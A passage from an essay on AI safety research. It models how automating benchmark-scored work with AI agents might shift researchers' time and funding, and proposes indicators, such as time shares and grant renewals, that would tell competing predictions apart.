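A small model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose scored and unscored work are equally important and people start by dividing their time equally. Agents then make an hour of human time 16 times as productive on scored work and don't affect the rest. Let h1 be the hours people spend on scored work, h2 the hours they spend on unscored work, and k the speed at which further results lose value, so that doubling the number of results divides the value of the next one by 2^k. People should move their time until an extra hour is worth the same on both:

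16 × (16·h1)^(−k) = h2^(−k), so h1/h2 = 16^((1−k)/k)

| How fast further results lose value | Human time on scored work | Scored results for each unscored one |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (k = 0.5) | 94% | 256 |
| Moderately (k = 1) | 50% | 16 |
| Quickly (k = 2) | 20% | 4 |

People should move into scored work in large numbers if further results lose value slowly, and leave it if the value falls quickly. A funder who only counts results would put everyone on scored work, because counting treats further results as if they never lost value (k = 0).

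For a fixed set of benchmarks, k is probably high. Agents that have reached 0.97 out of 1 have almost nothing left to gain. But people can write new benchmarks, and they have a reason to, because Chen and colleagues found that several benchmarks work much better than one. Some of the people freed by agents may therefore build more benchmarks for agents to optimise. That could be valuable, especially for risks that have no test yet, but the field would remain as attached to measurement as before.

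Funding may stay with scored work even if people leave it. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, or roughly $550,000 over a working year. Few safety groups could spend that much, but a funder could easily put most of a grant into agents and computing power while the people it supports work on something else. Those who leave scored work may also stay in technical research, since a machine-learning engineer whose benchmark project is automated can move to open-ended experiments or theory more easily than to lobbying. Institutional work might therefore gain little even if the hopeful prediction is right.

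### What would tell them apart

The number of scored safety papers rises in every row of the table, so it can't show which prediction is right. How people spend their time is more informative. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September 2026. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff moving into safety and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI also recorded which projects had an automatic score, it could track the share of human time spent on them. A fall in that share while the projects' output rose would favour the prediction that people move on to other work, whereas an increase would favour the prediction that scored work takes over.

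Funders could check whether researchers with many countable results still get their grants renewed much more often than equally well-regarded researchers with few. If they do, making papers easier to produce hasn't weakened the incentive to pursue countable results. If the gap narrows over the next few grant rounds, that incentive is weakening. Universities that adopt the three-work rule could similarly check whether a candidate's total number of papers still predicts who gets an offer.

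Tracking where the money and staff freed by automation go would help show whether institutional and epistemic work benefits. If the budgets of advocacy groups, regulators and forecasting projects grow faster than spending on agents and benchmarks, that would suggest the benefit has spread beyond technical research. New donors could produce the same pattern for unrelated reasons, so the best evidence would come from organisations that do both technical and non-technical work and start using agents at different times.
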